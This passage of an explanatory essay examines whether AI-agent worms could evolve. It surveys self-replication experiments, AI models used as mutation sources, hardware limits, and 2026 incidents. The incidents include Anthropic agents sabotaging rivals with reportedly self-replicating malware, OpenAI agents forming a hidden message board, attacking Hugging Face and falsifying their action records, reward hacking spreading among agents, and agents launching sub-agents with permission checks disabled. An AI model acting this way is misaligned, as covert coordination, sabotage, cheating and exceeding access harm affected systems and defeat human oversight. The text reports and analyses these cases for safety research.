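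Such a comparison would have needed a much larger experiment. The 15 runs produced only about 300 copies, and every run started from the original worm. If one copy in 100 had a useful edit, there would have been about three such copies, spread across separate runs.

The table sets these experiments against the conditions for evolution:

| Study | What replicated | Inherited variation | Differences in success between lines |
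|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Weights and harness, for one generation | None intended | Not tested |
| Air and colleagues | Weights, harness and prompt, for up to three hops | Minor differences in installation | Not tested |
| Guan and colleagues | Harness and text, for up to seven generations | Occasional edits, plus shared findings | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text, for up to five hops | Rewording on one of the three routes | Reworded chains got weaker, but no lines competed |

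Ticks in different rows do not, taken together, show that AI worms can already evolve. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, applies the sensible rule that separate demonstrations of each step don't establish that the whole sequence works. Success rates measured in one experiment also may not carry over to another.

People also set up every one of these replicators. They chose the starting point, and either told the agents to replicate or wrote the text that replicated. The results therefore concern what could happen once such a replicator exists, and provide little evidence about whether one would arise unplanned.

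### Models as a source of mutations

A breeding experiment makes it easier to study how much a language model raises the viable share. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Digital Red Queen* (2026), where a language model wrote and revised programs for the game Core War. Each round's new program had to beat the winners of all the earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the programs got better at fighting human-written programs that hadn't been used to develop them.

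Core War programs are written in Redcode, a brittle language. When Ofria and colleagues tried random mutations in it, they got almost no improvement. The two experiments differ in other ways, but their results probably differ mainly because one used random mutations and the other used a language model to make the changes. A model trained on text about Redcode can change an instruction and its arguments together, so that they still make sense.

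This is fairly strong evidence that programs can improve even when written in a brittle programming language. It is weaker evidence about worms, because the researchers' software scored the programs and chose which to keep. We also can't infer from the winning programs what share of the model's edits worked, because the failures were discarded.

The share of edits that are harmless or helpful may matter less for an agent than for a virus, because an agent may be able to test each edit to its own program before it makes a copy. If one in ten edits is harmless or helpful, ten tries give the agent a 65% chance of finding at least one, and it can discard the rest. A virus with the same odds would have to send out ten altered copies and lose about nine of them.

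Testing whether a copy spreads better is much harder than testing whether it runs. An agent can start a copy and see whether it responds. To find out whether the copy spreads better, the agent would have to release it and count its descendants, or predict the result. A good enough model might predict quite well, as human malware authors do. But none of these experiments measured how often a model's edits would make a worm spread faster, so the improving share, the most uncertain factor in the estimate of λ, is still unknown.

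### Large files, scarce hardware and easy targets

The size of its weights makes a self-copying model conspicuous. Slammer was 376 bytes, and the larger Qwen model is about 300 million times that size. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving so much data around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up what they already do.

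A worm doesn't always have to send the weights, though. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent noticed that the model was publicly available and downloaded it instead, which looks much more like ordinary traffic. In the Toronto experiment by Guan and colleagues, 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU, and copies on those machines queried a model running elsewhere. The size of the weights limits the number of fully independent copies more than the number of infected machines.

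A large fixed model might even help malware evolve. The harness and its text could change from copy to copy while the weights stayed the same, much as computer viruses changed while the operating system they relied on did not. But defenders could disable many copies at once by finding the few machines that run the model.

GPUs are a more serious limit. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that have a suitable GPU and that current models can break into. Less powerful machines can help a worm reach these servers. Matsuoka gives a worked example with two classes of agent, neither of which could sustain an outbreak alone. Because each class can infect the other, the number of infections still grows by about 9% per generation. Better isolation and limits on what can persist reduce the growth factor from 1.09 to 0.38.

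The targets in these studies were also unusually easy to attack. Palisade's servers each had one simple weakness, no defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The agents knew their target's address in advance. Every machine on the Toronto network was vulnerable and could reach every other, and none had antivirus software. A real network would have far fewer openings, and a failed attempt might alert somebody. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's isolation feature stopped their worm completely, but none of the public configurations they examined had it switched on.

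None of these worms tried to hide, so they could perform better or worse against an active defender than the tests suggest. Scientific American quotes David Lie, a Toronto professor, calling the adaptive worm a "wake-up call". Lie had no direct part in the research, though the researchers thank him for his comments on their manuscript. The call for early countermeasures doesn't depend on the worm being ready for use.

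The adaptive worm was also slow, needing hundreds of model responses for each target and about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. Slammer did most of its spreading within minutes. Faster hardware and better models would narrow this gap.

### Models small enough for a television box

The hardware limit would weaken if a capable model could run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman tested how close this is in an October 2026 Anthropic report, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual replication steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in order.

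Larger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. GLM-5.2, for example, spread to all eight machines in four out of five trials, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese article about the report. But it was too big to run on the devices. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would be as capable as GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small self-replicating models might follow soon after.

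The researchers also ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 linked television boxes, each costing about $55 and containing 4 gigabytes of memory. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If breaking into one new device takes 200 responses of 500 tokens each, the boxes would need about three days. That fits with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a replicator would take days to double in number. They add that it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

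At three days per generation, a lineage would go through about 120 generations a year and need about 260 years to go through as many as the citrate-eating bacteria did. It would therefore be a very poor candidate for evolution through random errors, but a few dozen generations might be enough if its copies could work out improvements and pass them on.

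## Replication and spread that nobody asked for among AI agents

People set up all of those AI replicators, but in several cases in 2026, AI agents spread things nobody had asked them to spread. In one study, agents reportedly wrote self-replicating malware. In the other cases, tools, plans and a habit of cheating passed from agent to agent, but no program is known to have copied itself.

### What copied itself in Anthropic's study

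The best candidate for an unplanned replicator comes from an August 2026 study in which Anthropic gave three Claude agents conflicting tasks. Each agent had to translate the same Python program into a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and none knew about the others. Each run used four virtual machines and lasted four hours, with 120 runs per model.

All the models soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rival programs and shut them down. One agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript one, so that a rival's script would leave it alone.

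Anthropic describes this as sabotage with "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware", and that phrase is nearly all the evidence of replication. The study doesn't report how many runs involved such malware, how many copies it made, or whether any copy reached a second machine. None of the examples it lists is clearly a program that copies itself. SecurityWeek mentions the malware in its headline but adds no detail on these points.

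The phrase might refer to a program that reinstalls itself, an obvious defence if a rival keeps deleting it. That would be self-replication on a small scale, rather like the Xerox worm replacing its lost segments. But the agents may have done the copying themselves, in which case their scripts were not replicators. One agent planned to give its script a new name each time it deployed it.

Some of the conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, and others when all but one gave up. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, reached a truce in 98% of its runs, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their own malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Any replication lasted a few hours at most, in a set-up of four machines.

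### Replicators that don't depend on errors

The evidence of replication is thin, but the case matters because the malware record doesn't cover it. The estimates of λ counted copying errors. Here an agent designed malware that no person had planned, so it didn't matter that computers copy code accurately or that random changes usually break it.

The number of replicators that arise this way depends on how often agents face situations where a self-copying program would help them, how often they decide to write one, and how often it works. Anthropic created such a situation just by giving out contradictory instructions. Even if only one four-hour run in 120 produced a real replicator, the rate would be nearly 1%. By contrast, there is no documented case of a worm arising by accident in fifty years of ordinary computing.

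Such events are also unlikely to be independent, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their code the same name. A situation that leads one agent to write a replicator could therefore lead many others to do so too, so there might be no cases for years and then dozens at once.

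However, unlike an accidental replicator, one designed by an agent has an author that can decide to remove it, as the truces show.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in the store and put a request for help in a folder's name. Other agents found the request and began to post messages in the same way.

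According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to find clues about how the test was scored.

The board grew through the recruitment of agents that OpenAI's tests had launched. It had 53 agents posting after three hours but only 76 after six. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

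An attack technique did spread among the agents. One agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files, a second reproduced it and posted its own version, and hundreds of others then joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part.

Techniques also improved as they spread. Agents developed increasingly sophisticated ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the agents METR examined used them, apparently only in small tests. Of these cases, this one comes closest to cumulative adaptation. But the agents worked out the improvements and adopted those that seemed useful, which is more like engineering than natural selection.

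According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and used a script to control servers they had broken into. An agent delivered the script by exploiting a flaw in the servers. The script wasn't a worm, because it did not break into new servers itself.

### Why the board came back

An earlier board had begun on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like it and added their own. That board lasted until early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage and erased the messages without understanding their significance. Agents started two new boards within little more than a day of the tests resuming. METR found that the agent behind the larger one didn't know about the other.

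Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that any process that culls groups of rogue agents will favour the most persistent ones, and gives the rebuilding of the board as an example. Müller and colleagues have the same worry about imperfect control. But erasing the board left no messages, so it couldn't have selected the more persistent ones, and the board came back because agents could invent it again.

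Training may have made the agents more likely to communicate without authorisation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The technical report adds that the agents that rebuilt the board came from a model trained while the first board existed. If communicating helped agents earn rewards, training would have strengthened that tendency in the model's weights, and every later instance would have inherited it. People would still have controlled the copying, but they would have unintentionally rewarded a trait they didn't want.

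The evidence for this is only suggestive. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when agents trained to work together also did so where they weren't supposed to. Communication might also have increased partly because there were more notes to find.

Agents could also inherit from earlier agents without training. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Erasing the store would have prevented this, but it can't remove learned behavior from a model's weights.

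Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI disabled the parts of the store used for messages a week later.

### Whether the cheating was contagious

Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have gathered badly behaved agents more than it corrupted well-behaved ones. Distinguishing these two effects requires controlling what each agent sees.

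*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating starts and spreads among AI agents, most of them with a single OpenAI model. Agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and were told not to tailor their code to the tests. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work, adding one cheat marked as accepted raised the share who cheated from 44% to 96%. So cheating can spread from one agent to another, though not with every model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

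Vaid also tested how far cheating would spread in networks of 256 agents. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds.

Some agents cheated without copying another agent. In the first round, at most six of the 191 other agents, or about 3%, could see the planted cheat, yet 11% cheated. A separate experiment suggests why. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, though they hadn't seen anyone else do it. The cheating rate also depended heavily on the problem, and none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second one.

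In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the idea spread but the program did not. Some versions of the idea were more persuasive than others. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 trials, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. But if each agent rewrites the cheat, the new version may not inherit whatever made the previous one persuasive.

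Cheating also carried over only weakly to new agents. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

The table compares the three cases with the conditions for evolution:

| Case | What spread | Inherited variation | Differences in success |
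|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study | Malware, reportedly self-copying | Not reported | Rivals shut down some programs, but nobody counted descendants |
| Hugging Face incident | Techniques, tools and messages | Yes, mostly designed by agents | Yes, agents took up what looked useful |
| Vaid's experiments | The idea of cheating | Weak | Yes, some versions were more persuasive |

The Hugging Face incident meets the conditions best, but only for techniques, which needed agents to understand and reuse them.

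### Test conditions and real systems

These situations were arguably artificial or short-lived. Anthropic gave its agents contradictory tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. *Mind Viruses* (2026) likewise studied self-spreading ideas in a simulated team of coding agents, and Anderson reads its results as showing that the risk is currently easy to reduce. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired its study, but does not say whether anything copied itself there.

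The objection is weaker for the Hugging Face incident. Nobody set up the message boards, the first lasted almost eight weeks, and the attack damaged a real company's security. But OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses for customers. In later tests, its production set-up reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Even with a 100-fold reduction, there could be ten times as many incidents if customers ran 1,000 times as many sessions.

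Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models without their usual safeguards broke into real computer systems because a test environment was misconfigured. In one of them, according to the security company Sophos, Claude created a malicious package and uploaded it to Python's public package registry. The package was meant to run inside the test environment, unlike the Shai-Hulud worm, which was built to infect further packages.

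Anderson reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents running Mythos 5 coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. As with the keys left in OpenAI's package store, something one agent made remained available to others after its run ended.

Ordinary use has shown less sign of trouble. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of a later model, Mythos 5.1, and found no overtly malicious actions. In very rare cases, the model started additional agents with their permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task. Starting another agent is a kind of copying, but it would produce further generations only if the new agents also started others.

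No program from these incidents is known to have kept copying itself outside a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if people would recognise such a program. One team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to a test that was using the board and advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
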